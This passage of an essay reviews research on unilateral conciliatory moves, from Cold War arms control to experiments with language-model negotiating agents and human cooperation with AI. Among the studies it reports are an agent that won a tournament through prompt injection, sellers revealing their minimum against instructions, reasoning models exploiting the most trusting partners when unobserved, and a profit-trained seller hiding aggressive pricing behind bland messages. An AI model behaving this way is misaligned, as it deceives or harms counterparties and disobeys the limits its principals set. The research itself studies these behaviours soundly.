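Bidgood and Revill use their three cases to advise governments that want a rival to reciprocate. A government should tell the rival privately before announcing the step, and act when both sides are at a similar stage in modernizing their weapons. The step should sacrifice something valuable and be hard to reverse. The government should then carry it out publicly, whether or not the rival responds or believes it. Bidgood and Revill add that their advice may not apply widely, because it rests on three American and Soviet cases.

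That caution matters because, if each of those four conditions is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them.

The evidence that private notice helps is particularly thin. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan the day before announcing the test halt in 1985, while Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours' notice in 1991. Bush sent a diplomat with a written summary and then telephoned, so the quality of the contact may matter more than the timing. But Bush and Gorbachev knew and trusted each other by then, and the cuts on offer were much larger. Bidgood and Revill say they cannot tell which of these factors made the difference. A treaty also followed Nixon's initiative, though he seems to have given no private notice.

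The cases also don't show that a step works better when it requires a greater sacrifice. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their own advisers or armed forces valued little, and both got a response. Gorbachev may well have sacrificed more by halting tests for 19 months while the other side kept testing. The separating condition in the theory of costly signals concerns what a move reveals about the side making it, but in these cases the rival seems to have cared more about what it would lose by reciprocating.

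In 1985, answering in kind would have meant stopping tests of new weapons that the United States wanted. In 1991, the Soviet Union could answer by scrapping weapons that it could no longer afford to keep or guard. In 2019, the United States would have had to keep a new class of missiles out of Europe and Asia just after freeing itself to build them. Similar stages of modernization probably help because two governments that have finished building both give up little by stopping. Five cases are too few to prove this, but the pattern suggests that the valve buyer's agent should open with a concession that the supplier can answer easily, perhaps with faster deliveries, and leave the price cut for later, though an easy answer would still be weak evidence that the supplier is trustworthy.

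Hard-to-reverse steps have somewhat better support, because the memory of 1961 hurt Gorbachev's offer in 1985. Bidgood and Revill find that a rival will read a unilateral move correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. This is their most discouraging finding for Osgood, because he designed GRIT for enemies who had no trust.

In Bunn and Holloway's nine cases, most of the successful initiatives were conditional, meaning that one side offered to act only if the other took a specified step. A leader who makes such an offer can answer critics at home, and the rival knows exactly what to do. But Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional initiatives of the 1960s. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States removed missiles from Turkey under a secret deal with Moscow. Both sides had already agreed what each would do, so this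 was hardly a unilateral move. The record shows that informal bargains can work, but it provides less evidence about moving first without one.

One of the nine cases also supports Evangelista's point about divided governments. The Soviet Union promised in 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and in 1985 Gorbachev asked the United States to join a halt in testing them. The Reagan administration responded with a test. The following year, Congress cut off money for testing the weapons against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing, and Congress kept some form of restriction in place until 1995. An agent whose concession is refused may have approached the wrong part of the other organization.

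### Because of unilateral acts, or in spite of them?

Gorbachev announced a much larger move at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He said the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years, without conditions, and would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. These withdrawals went beyond anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks.

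Western analysts disagreed about the cuts. Thomson (1989), in *Implications of the Gorbachev Force Cuts*, told a Senate subcommittee that an agreement along the lines NATO wanted now seemed possible. Eisenstein (1989), in *Arms control and disarmament*, warned against believing Soviet statements and feared that such cuts would lead to calls to remove nuclear weapons from Europe. NATO responded to some extent. In May 1989 it offered limits on combat aircraft, which it had earlier refused to discuss, and it later gave up a planned short-range nuclear missile.

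RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT*, a 1994 paper by Richard Bitzinger, questions whether GRIT succeeded for Gorbachev and asks whether arms control advanced because of unilateral actions or in spite of them. The case for "in spite of" is fairly strong up to 1987. The test moratorium did not stop American tests, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came out of formal negotiations. The 1988 troop cuts are better evidence that unilateral actions advanced arms control, since they removed much of the military threat that the talks were about. Bunn and Holloway think the cuts produced more important long-term results than any other initiative they studied.

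Senior Soviet officers complained that NATO had given too little in return and had refused to discuss naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Many people who believed Gorbachev had mismanaged the process supported the 1991 coup. If an agent gives generously and gets a slow or partial response, its client may likewise replace it before the benefits arrive.

### What the event data show

Some researchers have tried to settle such arguments by collecting reports of what governments did to each other, scoring each event for cooperation or hostility, and adding up the scores for each month.

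In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China using vector autoregression, which predicts each country's behavior from its own past behavior and that of the others. They concluded that the three countries reciprocated, and that relations had improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

Schneider and colleagues summarize simulations of what would happen if one country followed a particular strategy. A version of GRIT in which the initiator's cooperation grew steadily did better than tit-for-tat and every other version. In an extended version, relations kept improving only while the initiator kept up its unilateral measures.

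A simple example shows why persistence does well in such a simulation. Suppose a rival keeps 80% of last month's level of cooperation and adds 20% of whatever the other side did last month. One gesture worth 10 points raises the rival's cooperation by 2 points the next month, 1.6 the month after, and so on. Five consecutive monthly gestures raise it by 6.7 points. But each gesture, whether first or fifth, still adds 10 points in total over time. Effects in a standard vector autoregression add up in the same way, so a longer program produces more cooperation because it includes more gestures. The simulations therefore support persistence against a slow-moving bureaucracy, but they cannot show that later gestures persuade better than early ones, which Osgood's argument for continuing through silence depends on.

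Schneider and colleagues instead asked what had changed Soviet behavior. They took a database of events from 1948 to 1978, extended it to the end of 1989, and calculated Soviet "net cooperation" toward the United States for each of the 504 months. Net cooperation is the weighted total of cooperative acts minus the weighted total of hostile ones. Using an interrupted time series, they first modeled how each month's figure depended on earlier months, so as not to mistake an ordinary swing for a change. They then added a variable that switches on when the supposed cause occurs, and tested whether the series shifted by more than chance would explain.

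The variable for Gorbachev's rise to power was 0 before March 1985 and 1 from then on. The variable for unilateral initiatives was 1 in months when the Soviet Union took one of 21 listed steps, including the test moratorium and the 1988 troop cuts, and 0 in all other months. The t-value in the table is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

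| Possible cause | Estimated effect | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev in office | +34.8 points a month | 3.18 |
| Same, dated from December 1984 | +31.4 points a month | 2.90 |
| One more point of American cooperation that month | +0.24 points | 8.54 |
| Soviet unilateral initiatives | No significant effect | – |

The first estimate has an uncertainty range of roughly 13 to 56 points, but the shift was still large. American net cooperation would have had to rise by about 145 points to produce the same change through same-month reciprocity. No other change of Soviet leader had a lasting effect.

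This result is only weak evidence against GRIT, because the test was not well suited to finding its effects. The test measured Soviet behavior, but GRIT is supposed to change the behavior of the side that receives the concessions. The variable for initiatives also switched off after each month, so the test would miss trust that built up slowly. All 21 steps came after March 1985, so any lasting effect they had would show up as part of the Gorbachev effect. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate.

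The Gorbachev effect is less certain than its t-value suggests. Gorbachev took office on 11 March 1985, and new Soviet-American arms talks opened in Geneva the next day, so a variable that switches on that month captures the effects of both. The data are also noisy. From 1979 to 1989, the monthly Soviet scores correlated at only 0.52 with those from a rival database of the same relationship.

The third possible cause was American pressure. Schneider and colleagues found no significant shift in American behavior when Reagan took office, because relations had already soured under President Carter. They did find that Soviet behavior followed American behavior more closely in the Reagan years. A one-point rise in American cooperation went with a rise of 0.46 in Soviet cooperation that month and 0.21 the next, compared with 0.11 in the same month under Carter. They allow that American firmness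 may have made Soviet leaders watch the United States more closely. But both Reagan-era figures are positive, so American hostility tended to go with Soviet hostility, not with Soviet concessions. This looks more like matching than surrender to pressure, although years of pressure may still have helped bring a reformer to power.

### Which gestures do we remember?

Histories cover gestures that led to treaties, but gestures that got no response may be recorded only in archives. Suppose governments made 40 unilateral gestures and rivals answered 10. If historians remember 9 of the 10 successes but only 6 of the 30 failures, the success rate among known cases will be 60%, when the true rate was 25%. Bunn and Holloway only briefly mention several attempts in the 1970s that had little success, including an American effort to get something in return for giving up the neutron bomb.

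Some successes also go unnoticed. Only a few people knew at the time why the United States removed its missiles from Turkey. India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without a treaty, so a count of treaties would miss their restraint. Rabia Akhtar raises this case in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study.

Leaders also tend to make conciliatory moves when they already have some reason to expect a response, as Bush did in 1991, so their success rate is weak evidence of how such moves would work in a real deadlock. There is also no way to observe what would have happened in 1991 without Bush's speech. A company with thousands of supplier contracts can gather better evidence. It can record every conciliatory move its agents make, including those that suppliers ignore, and withhold the concession in some randomly chosen talks to learn what suppliers would have done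 anyway.

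## How do language-model agents make and answer concessions?

Researchers can run the same negotiation between software agents thousands of times, which was impossible with the superpowers. But the results go out of date quickly because each describes particular models, and newer models have since surpassed all the models discussed below.

The largest experiment is the GPT-4o-mini tournament by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which agents from 253 entrants met in one-off negotiations. Warmer agents reached more deals but claimed less value in each. Dominant agents, whose prompts stressed assertiveness, claimed more value when they reached a deal, but the two sides together created less. Dominance had no clear effect on how often agents reached a deal. This gives some support to holding firm, at least when the two sides will never meet again.

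### Warm words and actual concessions

The warmth score measured the wording of the prompts, not how far an agent moved its offers, so it can't be used to identify the conciliatory agents. Agents with warm prompts thanked their counterparts more, used more positive language and phrased more of their sentences as possibilities. An agent can do all of this while refusing to change its price, and a curt agent can still concede 15 days of credit.

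Warm agents could have claimed less per deal without conceding more, if they also closed difficult, low-value deals that cold agents lost. Suppose a cold agent closes 60 of 100 negotiations and earns 10 points in each. A warm agent closes the same 60 on the same terms, plus 20 difficult ones worth only 4 points each. Its total is higher, at 680 points rather than 600, but its average falls to 8.5 points per deal. To separate the effect of tone from that of concessions, an experimenter would have to give two agents the same schedule of offers and vary only the tone.

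The two most successful prompts also show that an agent can be both warm and firm. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, and its counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% in the tournament. The best all-round agent first worked out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, claimed more value than 93% of the other agents, and left its counterparts unusually satisfied.

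### Do models give too much away?

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, measured the offers players made in a trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every color. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value for each of the other colors, between 10 cents and a dollar. The players took turns proposing trades, for a total of nine proposals. The researchers recruited 216 people to play, then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program.

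People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models tended to offer more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and more often proposed trades that would have left them worse off. The statistical program asked for more than it offered. Other players often rejected its offers, but it captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains. In the three-color version, people captured 59% and GPT-4o captured 62%.

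GPT-4o's generosity therefore does not seem to have reduced its earnings, but it only played against copies of itself. Anything one copy gave away went to another copy, so the group's total is weak evidence of how the model would do against a person or the statistical program. Trading early could also rule out a better trade later. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80, then could not accept a $2.00 offer on the next turn because it had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents often committed their chips too early. They suspect that training on cooperative conversations is partly responsible, though their experiment could not test this.

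Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller could not go below $225,000 and the buyer could not go above $235,000, so there was $10,000 to divide. Each model played both roles in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had negotiated over the same house.

They also calculated a rigidity index by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and measuring the share of the talks that fell outside the phase of fastest concession. A score near 1 means a negotiator made its concessions in one short burst, and a score near 0 means it conceded steadily throughout.

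| | Median price | Seller's share of the $10,000 | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Shah and colleagues describe GPT-4.1-mini's buyer as over-compliant because it kept conceding from the first round to the last, yet it paid the lowest price the seller could accept. GPT-4o-mini's seller gave up the entire $10,000, but it scored as more rigid than people because it made its concessions within about one and a half rounds. The timing of concessions is therefore a poor guide to who lost. A better explanation for the low prices is that several of the models, when selling, revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

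The models also took little account of their bargaining position. In further tests, Shah and colleagues gave one side good alternatives and plenty of time, and the models tended to concede faster in this strong position than in a weak one. As a strong buyer with full details of the house in its prompt, o4-mini paid a median of $235,000, the most it was allowed. Without those details, it paid $225,000.

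This weakens the argument that a concession reveals desperation. If an agent concedes just as readily in either position, the supplier can't infer from its concession how much pressure the buyer is under. But the supplier may learn that this buyer's software concedes readily, which is more useful to know.

Some agents accept deals that leave their own side worse off than no deal. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested models as customers and suppliers and found that 15.1% of their contracts harmed an agent in this way. A simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule did better than the language models. For the valve buyer, this is a reason to check every concession against the client's limits with ordinary code.

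### Opening numbers

The opening price in a negotiation has a large influence on the final price. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simple sales between a buyer and a seller. When a model negotiated against itself, the correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

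A buyer that opens with a generous price to show goodwill may therefore end up paying a higher price. It is probably safer to open with a low price and make the conciliatory move on another issue, as the valve buyer does by offering earlier payment.

The models also differed in how well they did against one another. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer, so a company cannot assume that an agent's record in one role will carry over to the other.

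### Asking for something in return

A negotiator who knows what the other side wants can concede terms they care less about in return for terms they value more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Two agents running on Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery, warranty and color. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

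In their written reasoning, the agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the talks. But when an agent offered something it believed the other side wanted, it typically made no gain on its own priorities in the same offer, and sometimes took a loss. Telling the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's result from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. When the two sides wanted different car models or interior types, the seller often gave way without getting a higher price.

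In effect, these sellers made unilateral concessions without deciding to. A seller that concedes this way gives something up but gets few of the benefits of a conciliatory move, because it does not label the concession or invite a response, and the buyer may not even notice it.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan a trade before each offer, naming one thing to give and one thing to ask for. This is close to the contingent concession that Malhotra recommends. The final deals were no more efficient with planning than without it. When the agents knew each other's priorities, 20% of negotiations with planning ended without a deal, compared with 13% of those without it.

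Cosentino and colleagues call that a substantial fall in the deal rate, but it could easily be chance. Each figure comes from 100 negotiations. In two separate runs with no lists and no planning, 13% of negotiations ended without a deal in one and 5% in the other, a bigger gap than the one they attribute to the planning.

The efficiency result is more secure, and the transcripts suggest a reason for it. In one example, the buyer proposed a sensible exchange, the seller answered with a different one, and the two proposals interfered with each other. Two agents that both insist on conditional offers can stay stuck, just as two companies can. Cosentino and colleagues did not test deliberate unilateral concessions, so the experiment does not show that the agents would have done better with them. It also does not show what happens if only one side plans its trades, which is the choice the valve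 buyer has.

### Telling a generous partner from an exploiter

An agent that receives a concession has to judge who made it. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) set five small open-weight models against computer programs in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the valve table. The programs played either extortionate or generous strategies from the 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, and each match lasted 30 rounds. The table shows how much more often a model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones.

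| Model | Type | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +53 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +33 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, average | Instruction-tuned | −3 points |

The reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were better on average at distinguishing between the programs, but Olmo hardly distinguished between them. Llama was more likely to cooperate after the other side had exploited it than after both had cooperated. A concession to such an agent may be wasted, because it doesn't reserve its cooperation for partners who treat it well.

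The reasoning models recognized extortionate programs and responded by defecting, and their matches settled close to mutual defection. Defecting reduced the models' payoffs in these matches because the programs followed fixed rules, so it could not make them change strategy.

The reasoning models also tended to calculate the expected payoff of a single round, conclude that defection was better, and defect. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move in one round may not produce the best total. With that reminder, Qwen3-8B's difference rose from 53 to 80 points, mostly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model they tried it on.

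Osgood's announcements may have the same effect, since an agent that describes its concession as the first of several reminds its counterpart of the later rounds. But Jung and colleagues put the reminder in the model's own prompt, and a model may give less weight to the same sentence from the other side of a negotiation.

In one-round games with strangers, both types of model also cooperated more with partners who had good reputations, whereas the larger models in *CoopEval* made poor use of records of partners' past conduct. One worrying exception was that when nobody would learn what they did, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the highest possible reputation score than against those just below it. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the partners who seemed most trusting.

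### Believing claims and giving way

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares how model agents play in auctions, markets and public goods games with what game theory predicts for rational players. It reports that the agents conceded too much and were vulnerable to pressure and to opening numbers. An opponent who knows an agent's habits could profit from them. But conceding more than the theory predicts is not always a mistake, since the theory also predicts defection in a single prisoner's dilemma.

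More recent models were harder to read. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time, for up to six rounds. As soon as the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one agent knew its opponent's price limit, while the opponent had only a rough idea of the agent's.

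Theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the gain. With all five models it took less than half.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents moved toward ambitious offers from the uninformed ones. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's limit might bid $1.50 for rice that the seller cannot sell below $1.90. The seller knows a deal is possible because this buyer could pay $2.80, so it lowers its price to get one. The informed sellers in the car experiment had a similar problem, and in both cases knowing more about the other side seems to have made agents more accommodating.

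The informed agents tried to use their advantage. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It rated the uninformed agents as slightly too trusting, yet they got the larger share. They left doubtful claims unchallenged but did not adjust their prices in response, so an agent's friendly or credulous language is weak evidence that it will concede.

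This protection may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above an untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. The seller's prices became more aggressive, but its messages stayed bland. A client should watch what its agent agrees to pay, because a bad deal may not be apparent from the tone of the conversation.

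### Knowing whom to trust

Agents can also identify an opponent correctly and then fail to act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, and each deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but had to give respectable reasons for its votes. In the main setting, two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum. After each project, the honest agents scored how much they trusted the others and carried the scores into the next project.

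The researchers concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because other models they tried either agreed almost every time or often accepted deals below their own minimum. By the fifth project, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in at least 82% of cases in the main setting. But the trust scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals. Many hard bargainers kept rejecting acceptable offers from partners they trusted, and so voted on the same side as the saboteur.

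Detailed instructions on how to use the trust scores helped Grok a lot. In a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose from 46% without scores to as much as 69% with scores and instructions. The same instructions with random scores produced no significant gain, so Grok needed both accurate scores and instructions for using them. Gemini judged its partners at least as well as Grok did but gained much less from the instructions.

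The valve buyer's agent may have the same weakness. After the supplier has returned three concessions, the agent may describe it as reliable and still refuse to take the next step. Osgood's rule that a response should lead to a larger step would help, provided the client writes it down in advance with specific amounts.

### When one agent lowers its bid first

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to showing a conciliatory move and the response to it. In its bidding game, two agents running on Gemini Pro competed for shares of a network's capacity, which was worth 2 points in total. Each agent paid its bid and received capacity in proportion to it. If both play selfishly, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and earns 0.5 points. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9 points.

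Cutting a bid first is risky. If one agent cuts its bid to 0.1 and the other stays at 0.5, the first earns 0.23 points and the second 1.17. In the run that Yao and colleagues describe, both agents cut their bids in the same round, one to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder earned 0.57 points to its partner's 1.13, then decided to hold its bid and invite its partner to match it.

The agents got this plan from their prompt, which explained that low bids would benefit everyone, suggested a very low bid as a signal of cooperation, and told them to match low bids and punish exploitation. Both agents received this same advice, which is roughly tit-for-tat with a conciliatory opening. When Yao and colleagues told agents only to maximize their total over many rounds, the agents changed their moves slowly and explored little.

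The cost of the first move is clearer in a second game, in which two producers each choose how much to sell. The more they sell in total, the lower the price. The profits below follow from the game's formula.

| Round | First agent sells | Second agent sells | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5 | 23.4 | 31.3 |
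| 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 27.2 | 29 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

The first agent cut its sales twice before the second responded, just as the opening agent must cooperate twice in the break-even model. It lost about 2.6 points over those two rounds but more than recovered them by the end of round five. An agent that gave up after one unanswered concession would have missed the gain that made up for its loss.

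Yao and colleagues then made the second agent oversell in round six. The first agent retaliated at once and resumed cooperating after its partner cut its sales sharply. It cooperated less near the end, selling somewhat more in the ninth of ten rounds and playing entirely selfishly in the last. Cooperation also broke down in larger groups if the agents could see only total sales, and between two agents that valued the market very differently. A buyer should therefore expect less cooperation from a supplier's agent shortly before a contract expires, and should make its own concessions easy to trace to it.

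### GRIT as one instruction among twelve

*ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) includes GRIT by name in a set of twelve strategies for conversational agents. At each turn, the system adds one strategy to the agent's instructions. A small neural network predicts how well each strategy will do given the conversation so far, and the system picks one at random, favoring those with the best recent predictions. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

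In one example, a homeowner is in a dispute with a relative's partner who has outstayed their welcome. Without strategies, the homeowner kept insisting and the guest kept asking for another chance until time ran out. With the system, the homeowner first acknowledged the guest's position and suggested a short extension. The system then selected GRIT, and the guest offered to start looking for somewhere else to live and asked for a couple more weeks. The homeowner agreed.

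Across 14 difficult scenarios, the system raised GPT-4o's average score for the relationship between the two characters from 1.32 to 2.43, and its average score for achieving their goals from 6.52 to 7.11. These gains are for the whole system. Li and colleagues removed or replaced components such as the neural network and the random choice, but not individual strategies such as GRIT, so the results cannot show whether GRIT helped, had no effect or made things slightly worse.

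A one-turn instruction also leaves out most of what Osgood proposed, including announcing moves in advance and continuing to make them when the other side doesn't respond. The guest's offer was a small conciliatory move, but it came after the homeowner had softened, so it was closer to reciprocation than to an opening move.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares GRIT, tit-for-tat and firmness in the same long negotiation with current models as the counterpart. The valve buyer needs that comparison most, and researchers could run it fairly cheaply.

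In experiments, ordinary code should determine when and how much the agent concedes, and the language model should only write the messages. Otherwise, a model told to hold firm may concede anyway, and researchers would be testing its obedience instead of the strategy. Each strategy should be tested both with and without announcements, as in Betz's experiment, to separate the effect of explaining a concession from the effect of making one.

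The talks should start from a deadlock and continue for perhaps 20 or 30 rounds. The counterpart models should come from several developers, because most of the experiments above paired a model with itself, while a supplier will often use a different model. Private instructions could make some counterparts reciprocators, some opportunists and some hardliners. The main measure should be how much the conceding side earned, and the secondary measure should be how much the two sides cooperated.

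About 400 negotiations per strategy would be enough to detect a difference of one fifth of a standard deviation between two strategies, far smaller than any difference the 1978 GRIT experiment could reliably detect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues paid roughly $1,000 for 1,280 negotiations with four commercial models, or about 80 cents each, including the judging. Longer negotiations would cost several times more, but a company with thousands of supplier contracts could still afford to repeat the test whenever it changes its agent's model.

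## Do people return a machine's goodwill?

Osgood expected a friendly act to put some pressure on its recipient to reciprocate. Players in the laboratory responded to GRIT, but they usually thought their partner was a person. A sales manager who receives the valve buyer's 45-day offer may well know that it comes from software, and may feel no obligation to software.

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments with almost 2,000 people from Amazon's online labor market. Each person played a single game, for a few dollars at most, against an anonymous person or an AI agent. The Trust game comes closest to a conciliatory move. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

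In the other three games, the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, both players moved at the same time. Chicken is similar to the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst result for both players. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns most by cooperating too.

| | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
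|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they returned much less of it, except in the Stag Hunt, where the small difference (86% versus 80%) could be chance. In that game, a player who exploited a cooperative partner would have lost points. People therefore took advantage of the AI when they gained from it, rather than simply trying to beat it.

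In another game, the second player could take a risk for the first player's benefit with nothing extra to gain. The first player then chose whether to return the kindness, and 43% did so when the second player was a person but only 22% when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported significantly less guilt than those who exploited a person. Only about 50 first players in each group got to choose whether to return the kindness, but the result is consistent with the Trust game.

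### Does it depend on the country?

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American players. The last column below shows the average a first player in the Trust game would earn by cooperating. Stopping at once earns 30, so cooperating earns more on average only if at least 43% of second players cooperate.

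| First player | Second players who cooperated | First player's average points |
|---|---|---|
| Person, United States | 75% | 53 |
| AI, United States | 34% | 24 |
| Person, Japan | 66% | 46 |
| AI, Japan | 56% | 39 |

When the other player was American, the same opening move was worth the risk for an American but not for a machine, while in Japan it was worth the risk for both people and machines.

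The paper's summary goes too far in describing the exploitation of machines as absent in Japan. Over the two games, when Japanese players knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, they cooperated 69% of the time with people and 61% of the time with AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a drop of that size. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

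Americans who had exploited an AI also felt less guilty than those who had exploited a person. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5. Japanese players who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, and those who had exploited a person felt about as guilty.

A wider review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 and found a similar split. People trusted artificial agents about as much as they trusted other people, but they shared less with them and showed less moral concern, including guilt.

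If the American ratio carried over to the valve contract, an agent that took its estimate of p from research on human negotiators should cut it by more than half. An estimate of 20% would fall to about 9%, just below the 10.5% needed with ten rounds left. But these players met once and could not talk, whereas a buyer and a supplier deal with each other repeatedly and can talk.

### Repeated games and conversation

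In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built S#, an algorithm for repeated games that used prewritten messages to propose cooperative plans and punished partners who departed from those plans. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), summarizing the study in *Playing Against the Machine*, report that the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought human-machine pairs up to the level of human pairs. However, Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in only five games, and the players did not know for certain whether their partner was a machine.

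Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested whether that uncertainty mattered. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some of them truthfully which it was and told others the opposite. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that this design separates how well a bot plays from how people react to the label. The bots drew more cooperation than human partners did, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing a bot.

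More recent experiments use language models and tell participants so. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British universities each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another participant. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

| Partner and conversation | People's cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, none | 49% | 45% |
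| AI, once before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, before every round | About 77% | 69% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games, whether or not it could talk. People in the silent games therefore nearly always received a unilateral concession, yet an estimated 40% of them followed a policy of always defecting. After one conversation of up to three minutes, almost nobody followed that policy. This is encouraging for Osgood's proposal to announce concessions, although these conversations were two-way and a GRIT announcement can be one-way.

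The comparison between human and AI partners is less reliable. The sessions with human partners took place at a different university from the sessions in which people talked to the AI, and human pairs had 40 seconds to talk before each round instead of 120. Either difference could explain a gap of eight percentage points. The silent games took place at the same university as the human-partner sessions, but a gain of 35 points is too large to be explained by the choice of students. No human pairs played in silence, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have treated a silent person better than a silent AI.

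Conversation was not enough in an earlier experiment, reported in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time, and exchanged messages before choosing. Some partners were people and others were GPT-4 agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair agent weighed both sides' interests but slightly favoured its own.

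Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as people did. Students rated the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises, as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, but cooperated with them less. Ophelia Deroy, senior author of *Algorithm exploitation*, had predicted this response to a robot that always cooperates. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* quotes her: "we will use it to our selfish interest".

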